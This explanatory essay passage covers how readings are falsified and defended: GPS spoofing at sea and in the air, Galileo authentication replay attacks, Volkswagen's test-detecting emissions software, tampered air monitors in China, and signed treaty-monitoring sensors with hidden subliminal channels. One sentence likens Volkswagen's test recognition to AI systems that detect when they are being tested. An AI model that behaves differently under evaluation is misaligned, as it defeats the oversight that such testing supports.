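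The yacht was in open water, but the captain tried to keep her within 200 metres of a planned line, as if she were approaching a harbour between underwater hazards. The false signals first made her appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as she might in a current, so the captain steered slightly the other way. At about 15 knots, a turn of less than four degrees would have cancelled a real drift of that size. But the drift was false, so the correction took her off the line. If the false signals shifted her apparent position 200 metres to the left, she had to be 200 metres to the right of the line for the chart to show her on it.

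When the yacht was 200 metres off course, the researchers raised the false drift to two metres per second. They stopped increasing the error at 700 metres, and the yacht continued roughly parallel to its intended route. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the spoofing set off no alarms. The people on board felt the yacht turn, and its wake was visibly curved, but the electronic chart showed a straight line.

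Because the captain and crew were helping with it, the experiment is better evidence of what the instruments displayed than of how long an unsuspecting crew would have believed them. The researchers were also on board, whereas an attacker on another vessel would have to track the ship's position and speed from a distance. Even so, the attack did not depend on the crew being careless. They moved the ship as the attacker wanted by promptly correcting its apparent drift.

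### How often it happens

Reports of GPS spoofing in the incident database of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent (IATA, 2026). Some of the increase may come from crews becoming more willing to report interference. IATA also estimated that aircraft lost GPS 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 31 in 2022 (The Hitavada, *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern*, 2025).

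Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference, estimates that it affects around 900 flights a day (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). That is fewer than nine in every 1,000 of the world's about 106,000 daily flights. The two estimates need not conflict, since one flight can lose GPS several times and not every loss is due to interference. But neither measures how many aircraft displayed a false position.

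EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The official count may have missed most spoofing, unless the estimate was far too high.

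Most of the interference is around the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic, where armed forces use it against drones and missiles and often disrupt civilian traffic by accident. It also occurs elsewhere. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes a disruption on 9 November 2026. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (RNTF, 2026) reports on a Georgia Tech study of ship movements. RNTF, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, campaigns for alternatives to GPS.

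Not all GPS interference is hostile. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS. Tracking data showed one container ship briefly exceeding 100 knots, an impossible speed that made the error easy to recognise. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) quotes the minutes of the local harbour safety committee, which named a GPS testing event as the likely cause. Visibility was good that night, and all the ships reached port safely.

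Faragher says that satellite navigation interference caused two groundings and a collision in 2025, at a total cost of about $100 million. The best-known case that year was the MSC Antonia, a container ship that ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May. Ships broadcast their positions to one another through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The positions broadcast by the MSC Antonia jumped about and at one point placed the ship about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Windward, a maritime data company, concluded that spoofing had probably caused the grounding, Schuler (2025) reported in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*. Pole Star Global, also a maritime data company, called the interference jamming but described false signals.

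No official accident investigation is known to have confirmed that false satellite signals caused the MSC Antonia to run aground, and Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not confirmed it either. The AIS data are good evidence of interference, because a ship normally broadcasts the position from its own receiver. But they are weaker evidence of why the ship ran aground, since they don't show which instruments the crew were using to steer.

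If interference was the cause, it probably didn't work as it had on the yacht. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* says the ship seemed to jump hundreds of miles and her crew became disoriented. Nobody would mistake a jump of that size for a current. The crew would have known that the reading was false but not where they were, much like the crew of a ship whose signal is jammed.

### Warnings that crews stop believing

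A false GPS signal can change the time on an aircraft's clocks as well as its position on the map, because the clocks get their time from GPS and a receiver calculates time and position together. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists time shifts and false terrain warnings among the signs of interference that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes to pilots.

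A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground ahead. If a false signal places the aircraft near a mountain, the system may call out "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" while the aircraft is flying safely over the sea. Likewise, a false position over flat country could prevent a warning when the aircraft is actually approaching a mountain.

The FAA told pilots in a 2024 briefing that they must either ignore such alerts or follow the required checklists and carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. It added that they can't mute the spoken warnings or turn them down. An airline pilot told Hunt anonymously that crews sometimes silence them with the terrain inhibit switch. The switch also blocks real terrain warnings from the same function until someone turns that function back on.

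Ignoring the warnings is a reasonable response to experience. If a crew hears 100 false terrain warnings for every true one, a pilot who assumes that all are false will be right 100 times out of 101. But the one mistake may kill everyone on board, whereas a needless climb usually just uses some fuel and makes extra work for the crew and air traffic control. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt he feared that pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems as false alarms became normal. The FAA warns in its guide that such trust can be difficult to regain, and RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* quotes the FAA's list of possible effects on pilots, which includes delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts.

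A near-accident on the Great Barrier Reef shows that an operator can dismiss an alert as false even without spoofing. The GPS on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar malfunctioned, and an operator monitoring traffic from shore saw an unusual grounding alert for the ship. According to *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, the operator judged the alert to be erroneous, so the pilot and crew received no timely advice that the ship appeared to be close to the reef. Some airline crews, by contrast, get false alerts every week.

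False signals can also contribute to an accident without deceiving anyone. On 25 December 2024, the pilots of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near the city, where fog made landing by beacon difficult. They turned back after two failed landing attempts. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin has said Russian air-defence missiles exploded near the plane. Figuet doesn't regard interference as the primary cause, but he and Faragher think the flight would probably have landed without it.

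### Checks on board

An inertial system measures an aircraft's acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate how far it has moved. It needs no outside signal, so a transmitter can't spoof it directly, but its small errors add up over time. If the calculated position drifts by a kilometre an hour, a three-kilometre disagreement with GPS after three hours could be due to drift alone. A spoofer who shifts the GPS position away from the true one by less than a kilometre an hour can therefore keep the disagreement small enough to pass as drift.

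Many inertial systems use GPS to correct their drift, so they are not an independent check on it. The blog techntrek (2026), which quotes the FAA's guide, explains that an inertial system may accept a false position and keep reporting it after the real signals return. A crew that switches from GPS to the inertial display may then see the same error.

Ships have a simpler version of the same check, called dead reckoning, in which the crew or the chart system estimates the position from compass heading and speed through the water. This leaves out currents and wind, so some disagreement with GPS is normal. Bhatti and Humphreys designed a detector that allows for these effects. For the worst kind of slow attack, they calculated a chance of about 90 per cent that the ship would leave the 200-metre corridor before the detector raised an alarm. They also tested the detector on the recorded data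 from the yacht, where it missed the first stage of the attack. It caught the faster second stage before the error reached 700 metres in four of the five versions they tried, which differed only in when the checks began.

In simulations, the detector was almost certain to catch any plausible attack before the ship's position error reached seven kilometres. That is good enough in mid-ocean but not near a reef, where the safe channel can be much narrower.

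Radar is better near land, because a crew can compare the echoes from a coastline with the chart. Some radars use GPS to hold the picture still as the ship moves, so under spoofing the land may appear to slide across the screen. But Bhatti and Humphreys point out that radar echoes often don't match the charted coastline well even in normal conditions, because of tides and imprecise charts, so many crews don't make the comparison or don't trust it. Radar also reaches only about 20 km and doesn't show underwater rocks. Comparing radar with the AIS positions of nearby ships is no more reliable, because those ships also get their positions from satellites and may be receiving the same false signal.

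A crew that can see and correctly identify two charted landmarks can take bearings on them to find its position without radio. Far from land, the crew can use the sun and stars, but it also needs to know the time. A clock error of five seconds shifts the calculated position by 0.02 degrees of longitude, or about two kilometres at the equator, which is small compared with the method's other errors. An ordinary quartz clock can provide the time independently of GPS, as long as nobody sets it from GPS.

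Such checks work only if people believe them over the screen. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. Its navigation unit switched to dead reckoning, and nobody noticed. By the time the ship approached Nantucket, it was 31 km off course. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and they kept trusting the displayed position even after a lookout sighted blue and white water ahead. Minutes later the ship ran aground. Afterwards, a second satellite receiver became standard, which protects against a loose cable but not against spoofing, since both receivers pick up the same false signals.

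Aircraft can also navigate by ground beacons, if someone maintains them. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. Ships have fewer such alternatives. In 2010, the US Coast Guard abandoned Loran-C, the only widespread radio backup to satellite navigation.

A receiver can also detect false signals by comparing when they arrive at two antennas. Real satellites are in different parts of the sky, so the small difference in arrival time varies from one satellite to another. If one transmitter sends all the signals, the difference is the same for all of them. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this technique especially promising for ships, which have room for a second antenna. An attacker would need several transmitters in the right places to defeat it.

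### Galileo's authentication

Galileo now authenticates the data in its open signals through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which Wang and colleagues describe as the only operational service of its kind. It works only with receivers that support it, some of which Septentrio and u-blox already sell. OSNMA doesn't authenticate GPS signals, so it doesn't help a ship that relies on GPS alone.

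Each satellite sends its data with a short code calculated from a secret key. The system releases the key later, usually in the next 30-second block of data, and the receiver uses it to check the code. A forger doesn't have the key in time to fake current data, and once the key is public, the receiver should reject any new message that uses it. The receiver can check that the key is genuine because the keys form a mathematical chain that leads back to a digitally signed key.

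To reject old keys, the receiver needs to know the approximate time from a source other than the satellite signal. That time can typically differ from satellite time by up to 30 seconds. This limit excludes a recording from the day before, but it is far longer than the microseconds that determine position. An attacker can therefore pick up genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them a second later in another. Their authentication codes are still valid because the data hasn't changed. The receiver treats the common delay as an error in its clock and calculates the position of the antenna that picked up the signals instead of its own. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that kept the delay within 30 seconds and worked against a receiver with OSNMA.

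They also show how to use much older signals. Some receivers get their reference time from the internet or a connected computer without adequate protection. If an attacker can set that clock back to match a recording, the recording passes the time check. He can also forge signals for a place of his choice, using keys that are already public, as long as the receiver's clock is set back. The team tested its attacks on two commercial receivers and two software-based ones. All the attacks passed authentication and produced the false positions and times the researchers had chosen.

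This is harder than ordinary spoofing because the attacker has to falsify the clock as well as the radio signal. A receiver with its own protected clock would block the attack that replays old signals. If that clock drifted by a second a day, it would stay within the 30-second limit for about a month without correction. A protected clock would not stop the live rebroadcast, although a well-designed receiver ought to flag a sudden one-second change in the calculated time as a possible attack. Researchers are also working on a separate Galileo Signal Authentication Service, intended to protect the ranging signal as well as the data it carries. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) presents a platform for simulating this service.

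### A magnet near a current sensor

An attacker can falsify a solar inverter's readings from outside, just as with a radio receiver. Inverters convert the output of solar panels into alternating current for the grid, and they control themselves using current and voltage sensors that a magnetic field can disturb. Mohammad Al Faruque of the University of California told pv magazine that his team had built a remotely controlled electromagnetic device from about $45 worth of parts and hidden it in a coffee mug. When placed near an inverter, the device changed the sensor readings without anyone opening the inverter or touching its software. Al Faruque knew of no real attack of this kind, though he thinks most would go unreported. His team has begun to develop sensors that resist outside magnetic fields, but they cost more. In the meantime, plant operators can keep strangers away from the inverters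 and check for objects left beside them.

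## Volkswagen's emissions software and other falsification by interested parties

An outsider has to get a magnet close to a solar inverter to falsify its readings, but a manufacturer builds its own products and writes their software. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the pollution limits in the laboratory but far exceeded them on the road. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

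The laboratory readings were true but misleading, because Volkswagen had installed software in about 590,000 cars that reduced their emissions during tests. Inspectors at a plant would be misled in the same way if the manager lowered the pressure for their visit.

### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. The American NOx limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. To sell a model, manufacturers needed a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and they supplied the test results themselves. They also had to declare any design feature that changed the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or similar conditions. The law bans "defeat devices", which weaken the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine.

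For the test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 km and has a top speed of about 91 km/h. Using the same schedule every time lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy for a program to recognize.

The indictment of six Volkswagen managers and employees, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2017), says that engineers designed the software from 2006 to recognise these schedules. EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 lists the inputs it used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it ran them much less effectively, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting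 emissions at up to 40 times the limit. (An indictment contains accusations, not findings against the individuals, but the company admitted the scheme.)

Running the emissions controls all the time would have made the cars harder to sell. Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution. According to the indictment, using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer service intervals.

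In the 2.0-litre cars, the emissions controls put extra stress on the exhaust system. Parts began to fail in customers' cars around 2012, and engineers suspected the software was treating ordinary driving as a test and leaving the controls on for too long. They changed it so that every car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. If the engineers were right, the broken parts were physical evidence of the deception, but a mechanic who didn't know the car had two modes would have seen only a faulty exhaust.

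### The road tests in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in real traffic. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) covers three cars but does not name their makes. The university later identified two as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). Both had the same 2.0-litre engine. To reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), one stored NOx in a catalyst, called a trap, that the engine cleaned at intervals. The other injected urea, as did the third car, which came from another manufacturer.

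The team rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner, so Volkswagen had no chance to prepare them. A scan of the cars' own diagnostic systems found no faults. This was weak evidence for the Volkswagens, because Volkswagen also controlled their diagnostic software, but the team didn't rely on the scan to measure emissions.

A probe in the exhaust pipe fed a portable gas analyser inside the car, a meter measured the exhaust flow, and a satellite receiver recorded the distance travelled. Multiplying the NOx concentration by the flow gives the amount emitted each second. The equipment had its own petrol generator, because drawing power from the car would have put an extra load on the engine. The team also took the two Volkswagens to a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, where they could compare the portable analyser with laboratory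 instruments.

The five routes were a motorway near Los Angeles, a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles street route was essentially the one engineers had used to develop the federal test schedule.

| Car | Laboratory NOx, compared with the limit | Road NOx, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with trap | About half | 15 to 35 times |
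| Volkswagen with urea | Just over a third | 5 to 20 times |
| Third car, with urea | Not part of the CARB tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The Volkswagen with the trap therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Ordinary differences between the two settings can't account for much of this. With the equipment on board, the car was about 9 per cent heavier than its certification weight. Burning soot out of its particle filter raised NOx by 19 to 90 per cent. The engine was already warm when the road tests began, which should have made its emissions lower than in a laboratory test that starts cold.

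Thompson and colleagues also drove the urea-equipped Volkswagen from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of 3,968 km. Cold and rain stopped the gas analyser for about 40 per cent of the distance. Over the rest, the car's emissions averaged six times the limit. They stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on, so a single road test on a flat motorway might have cleared the car.

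No two road drives are the same, which helps to explain why regulators preferred to test cars on rollers. The third car drove the Los Angeles street route on a public holiday, at an average of 38 km/h, while the Volkswagens had averaged 24 km/h on working days. Its better result there is partly due to lighter traffic. An excess of 50 per cent on such a route could mean very little, but an excess of 1,400 per cent or more on every route needs an explanation.

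The study did not establish the cause, and the team confined its conclusions to the three cars. The third car's result on the mountain road illustrates that emission controls can perform badly without software that recognises a test.

### Eighteen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in about March 2014, two months before the date on the final report. In April, according to the indictment, one employee reported that some presenters suspected the cars could detect when they were on the rollers, and wrote, "We will have to be careful with this going forward." In May, an executive was told in a memorandum that the company could not give the authorities a full explanation and that they would probably test for a defeat device.

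CARB and EPA first asked why the cars emitted more on the road. In October 2014 Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Both do affect emissions, so the regulators had to spend time ruling them out. According to EPA's notice, Volkswagen recalled the cars in December to install new software, but CARB's tests found that this brought only a limited benefit. The indictment alleges that a software update from about this time, which Volkswagen presented as an improvement, contained the steering-wheel check. If so, the update made the defeat device in some customers' cars more effective when they brought them in for repair.

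CARB then ran a special laboratory test that repeated one part of the official test over and over, as it described in its letter to Volkswagen of 18 September 2015. NOx emissions rose as the run went on. This was better evidence than another road test because the rollers and the laboratory were the same as before, and hills or traffic could not explain the rise. Poorly designed controls might still have behaved like this, but Volkswagen had fewer explanations left.

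The company had an incentive to keep supplying them. In May and June 2015 one of the accused wrote to colleagues about finding "good arguments" for the regulators, and in August another told a CARB official that the cars showed "irregularities" or "abnormalities". He also relayed a manager's explanation that a colleague was being left out of a coming meeting so that the colleague would not have to "consciously lie".

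By then the regulators were threatening not to certify the 2016 models, which would have stopped Volkswagen from selling them. On 19 August an employee departed from a script managers had approved and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on rollers than on the road. An executive formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company said three generations of the engine had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

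The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says the conspirators obstructed the regulators for more than 18 months. A road measurement had shown the regulators that something was wrong, but to learn the cause they also needed their own tests, the power to refuse a certificate, and an employee who disobeyed instructions.

### How much was luck

The study was a strong check on Volkswagen because the company had not chosen the analyser, the roads or the day, but nobody had planned it as one. ICCT officials told Reuters that they had expected American diesels to be cleaner than those sold elsewhere, because American standards were tougher (Reuters' *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*). The university's emissions centre wrote in its slides that "Serendipity played a major role" (CAFEE (2019)).

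The project was also small. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact to November 2012 and recall that the team asked for about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Volkswagen's American settlements and penalties later came to about $20 billion. The team had only three cars to choose, so a slightly different selection could have left out Volkswagen.

The first of the cars had gone on sale in July 2008, so the deception had already lasted more than five years. Researchers at the European Commission had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. An undemanding test could explain this, and probably did for many cars, which made deliberate cheating harder to identify. The United States already required road measurements with portable equipment for heavy lorries, but not for cars.

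The size of the excess also helped expose the deception. If the cars had emitted only twice the limit on the road, the West Virginia team might well have attributed the difference to hills and traffic. The case is therefore good evidence that an outside measurement can expose a large deception, but we can't infer much from it about how many smaller ones go unnoticed.

### Cotton in the air monitors of Xi'an

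Some local officials in China had a similar interest in a good result and falsified readings by a much simpler method. Xi'an, a city in the north-west, had 13 air-quality stations that sent hourly readings to a national monitoring centre in Beijing. The centre published the readings and used them to rank 74 cities. Officials in Xi'an's Chang'an district were therefore accountable for the readings from a station in their own district.

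The national centre had hired an outside company to run the station to keep the district from interfering, and nobody else could enter without permission. In February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. The head of the district's monitoring office helped with the move, kept a key and memorised the password of the station's computer. Over the next month he and others went in repeatedly and stuffed cotton yarn into the sampler, the inlet through which the instruments draw air. This account comes from China's Supreme People's Court, which published the judgment as a model for other courts (Guiding Case No. 104).

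This was spoofing because the cotton altered the air before it reached the instruments, which then recorded cleaner air than people outside were breathing.

On 5 March the national centre noticed during a routine review that the station's readings were unusually low, and an inspection uncovered the tampering. The officials either had not thought to make the readings believable or had not been able to. Air pollution drifts across a city, so a station that records clean air while its neighbours record smog stands out. Blocking all 13 samplers by similar amounts would have been harder to detect from the readings alone. Two of the men went back on 7 and 9 March to delete recordings from the station's security camera, but the centre had already noticed the low readings.

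In June 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted five people of damaging a computer information system and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. One was the head of the district's environmental protection bureau, who had known of the tampering and had asked only for lower figures. The cotton had not changed the system's code, but the court reasoned that blocking the sampler interfered with the system's collection of data.

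The practice continued after the convictions. In 2018 China's environment ministry reported that people working for officials in Linfen, a heavily polluted city in Shanxi province, had interfered with six national monitoring stations more than 100 times in a year by blocking the inlets and spraying water. A court convicted 16 people. By then the national government had taken over running such stations from local authorities, but local officials could still send people to tamper with them.

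### New tests and later cases

American regulators responded to Volkswagen by making their tests less predictable. EPA wrote to all car makers on 25 September 2015 to say it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported, and CARB announced enhanced testing of diesel cars. In a letter of 2 November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that non-standard test schedules had revealed the same behaviour in its 3.0-litre models. One of the settlements required the company to test its cars on the road with portable equipment.

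The European Union went further and made a road test part of the approval of new car models from September 2017. Officials had been considering this, along with randomly generated laboratory schedules, before the scandal broke. At first the rules allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, partly because portable analysers are less accurate. Both Volkswagens in the California study would have failed even with that tolerance, but a manufacturer could still conceal a smaller excess.

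A random schedule is hard for software to recognise in advance, but the software may find other signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that never moves. People who test AI systems, or any other product that can sense its surroundings, have the same problem. Testing a car borrowed from its owner on a public road removes most signs of a test, but perhaps not all, since the tester still has to attach equipment to the exhaust.

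Later cases suggest that manufacturers were still tempted to cheat. In December 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a penalty of $1.675 billion over US claims that about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks contained defeat devices. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing. In January 2025 Hino, a Japanese lorry maker owned by Toyota, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to a cruder fraud. US prosecutors said that its engineers had altered emissions data for years and had sometimes made up results without running a test. A less predictable test schedule does not prevent this kind of fraud if the manufacturer does the testing, so the regulator has to obtain an engine and test it independently.

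## Treaty monitoring with instruments in the other side's hands

A regulator who distrusts a carmaker can borrow one of its cars and test it elsewhere, but a government that wants to know whether another state is testing nuclear bombs underground may have to leave instruments on that state's territory for years. The host state, which has the most reason to falsify the readings, then controls the fence, the electricity supply and the telephone line. Engineers who design such equipment therefore assume that the host will cheat if it can.

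The device must let the monitoring state verify that nobody has altered the data, and let the host verify that it sends only what both sides agreed to. Without the second check, the host has good reason to refuse the device, because a foreign sensor near a military base could also be used for spying.

### Seismic stations and secret keys

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for seismic stations that would monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Sandia lists "downhole encryption" among its contributions to treaty monitoring. It was meant to protect the data in the borehole, next to the sensor, before they reached equipment the host could easily get at.

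The simplest protection is a secret key that only the station and the monitors know. In an example from Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), the station adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits. The monitors decrypt the result and check that the zeros are there. If the host invents an encrypted message without knowing the key, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing those zeros.

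Encrypting the station's messages satisfies the monitors but not the host, who can't tell whether they report ground vibrations or lorries arriving at a nearby base. If the monitors give the host the key, it can read every message but can also forge new ones. As a compromise, the monitors can hand over each key just after the station has used it, much as Galileo navigation satellites do, but the host then discovers any spying only after the information has left the country.

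Two-key encryption works better. The station encrypts with a private key, and anyone can decrypt with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The host can decrypt each message and compare it with what it expected (perhaps from a seismometer of its own) before sending it on, but it can't forge a message. Most digital signatures now provide the same protection by leaving the message readable and attaching a code that anyone can check with the public key.

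Monitors who hold the signing key could still invent an explosion, sign the false data and accuse the host, and a third country could not tell who was lying. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes linking two or more authentication systems, one from each party, so that a forgery would need every party's cooperation. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and none of the data has to be kept secret from anyone.

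Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the host could deceive only by manipulating the data, for example by forging, altering or resending them. If the host shakes the ground beside the sensor, or shields it from a real tremor, every signature will still be valid.

### Data hidden in a signature

Simmons recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The locations had to stay secret because the Soviet Union could otherwise have aimed only at the full silos. Under the plan described in ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), each silo would have a sealed unit containing sensors and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When the Soviets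 sent a query, the unit would answer "missile" or "no missile" with a code proving the answer was authentic. If the field held 100 missiles, the Soviets should get 100 positive answers.

Simmons realised that the code could carry a hidden message. His simplest example uses two secret encryption keys that both match the same public decryption key. The device uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. With either key, the host decrypts the message and finds exactly the agreed text. The receiver knows both secret keys, so he can tell which the device used.

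Practical signature methods can leave much more room. In one that the cryptographer Taher ElGamal had just proposed, a device with the secret key *u* signs a message *m* by picking a random number *r*, calculating *x* from it, and finding a *y* that satisfies

*m* = *ux* + *ry*

The signature consists of *x* and *y*. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. In practice this number is hundreds of digits long, but a toy example can use 22. Suppose that *u* is 3, *m* is 8, and *x* is the remainder when 5 to the power *r* is divided by 23. If the device picks 7 for *r*, then *x* is 17 and *y* is 19, because 3 × 17 + 7 × 19 is 184, which leaves 8 when divided by 22. If it picks 9, then *x* is 11 and *y* is 7, because 3 × 11 + 9 × 7 is 96, which also leaves 8.

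Both signatures are valid for the same message. Anyone who knows *u* can put the numbers into the equation and solve for *r*. A device programmed to choose *r* can therefore send its maker a secret 7 or 9 while the host sees only a correctly signed 8. To someone who doesn't know *u*, a chosen *r* looks like a random one. Simmons showed that such a signature can hide as much information as the open message contains.

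In the silo plan, the Soviets would have built the module and known its key. From two hidden bits in a "missile" answer, they could have learned which quarter of the field it came from, and from ten they could have identified the silo. According to Simmons, the first version of the trick could carry only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature methods could conceal a couple of hundred.

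The historical account is less certain than the mathematics. Simmons wrote it about 20 years later. According to ScienceBlogs, a reader who knew about missiles doubted his description of the treaty limits and thought he might have confused the Minuteman with another missile. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the flaw existed in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

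The usual remedy is to stop the device from choosing *r* by itself, and cryptographers have since designed signature systems that provably leave no room for a hidden message. The host also has to watch for signals outside the signature, such as a device answering slightly early or late to send information. The host can prevent this timing signal by holding every message and forwarding it at a fixed time.

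### Signed data from the test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Its stations detect vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and test the air for radioactive particles and gases. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key methods for a treaty with many members. If the members shared one secret key instead, every state that could check the data could also forge them.

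Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the stations authenticate their data. A small security device generates the station's private key internally, and the station signs each block of data with it. The equipment is in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any opening. The data centre in Vienna checks the signatures and excludes data that fail the check from its search for explosions. Commands to the station also need a signature, which makes it harder for an intruder to start a false calibration.

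Signing is routine work for station staff. In April 2026 the CTBTO held a three-day course on how to generate keys and install certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. Member states nominate the attendees, so the person who sets up a station's key may work for the government that the station monitors. That person should not be able to copy the key, because the security device generates it internally. But if they can get into the vault without triggering the switch, they may be able to disconnect the seismometer and feed in a recording for the station to sign.

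The network therefore has a second check, which doesn't depend on keys. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. The waves from a large underground explosion cross borders within minutes, and the host can't alter what seismometers in other countries record. A small explosion is harder to verify because only the nearest stations may detect it, and these may all belong to the host.

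The host could also make the signatures fail on purpose so that Vienna ignored the data. This would leave a visible gap in the record, which would be hard to explain if it coincided with a suspicious tremor. A Sandia review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), raised a different concern, that the Vienna data centre might be a single point of failure for the whole network. Signatures reduce this risk because a member state that receives the original data can check them at its own data centre, without relying on Vienna.

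The treaty also provides for inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compare ways to protect the readings on the inspectors' tablets. A code based on a shared secret key is faster to calculate, but both sender and receiver can produce it, so it can't prove to an outsider who sent the data. A digital signature proves who sent the readings, and the inspector can't later deny having sent them. Mukhortova and Afonin point out that this could let the inspected state blackmail an inspector, and suggest a kind of signature that only chosen recipients can verify.

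### Cameras, seals and visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz, has to track nuclear material that may stay in one building for decades. Inspectors can't weigh it every day, so the agency tries to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the material they last measured is still where they left it. According to an older IAEA article, the system included over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

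A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. In a typical design, a wire or optical fibre loops through the lid, and nobody should be able to open the lid without leaving permanent damage. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the contents. Some electronic seals also report by radio as soon as someone breaks the fibre.

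Cameras need more protection because the host could cut the cable and send a recording of a quiet room (a replay attack). Skogmo's *TRACE* (1989) describes a system that adds a 10-bit code to the camera's digital data. A false code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so one substituted picture might get through, but a long sequence almost certainly would not. The camera and the circuit that calculates the code must both be inside a protected enclosure, or the host could feed the recording into the circuit and get valid codes.

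The IAEA says its newer cameras have a secure core that protects the optical sensor and the most important electronics, and a separate mechanism that guards the encryption keys. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes similar rules for a family of treaty sensors. Each sensor signs its data at the source and numbers its messages, so a missing or repeated one stands out. Opening the enclosure destroys the signing key. The host can still disable the camera, but can no longer use it to sign false pictures.

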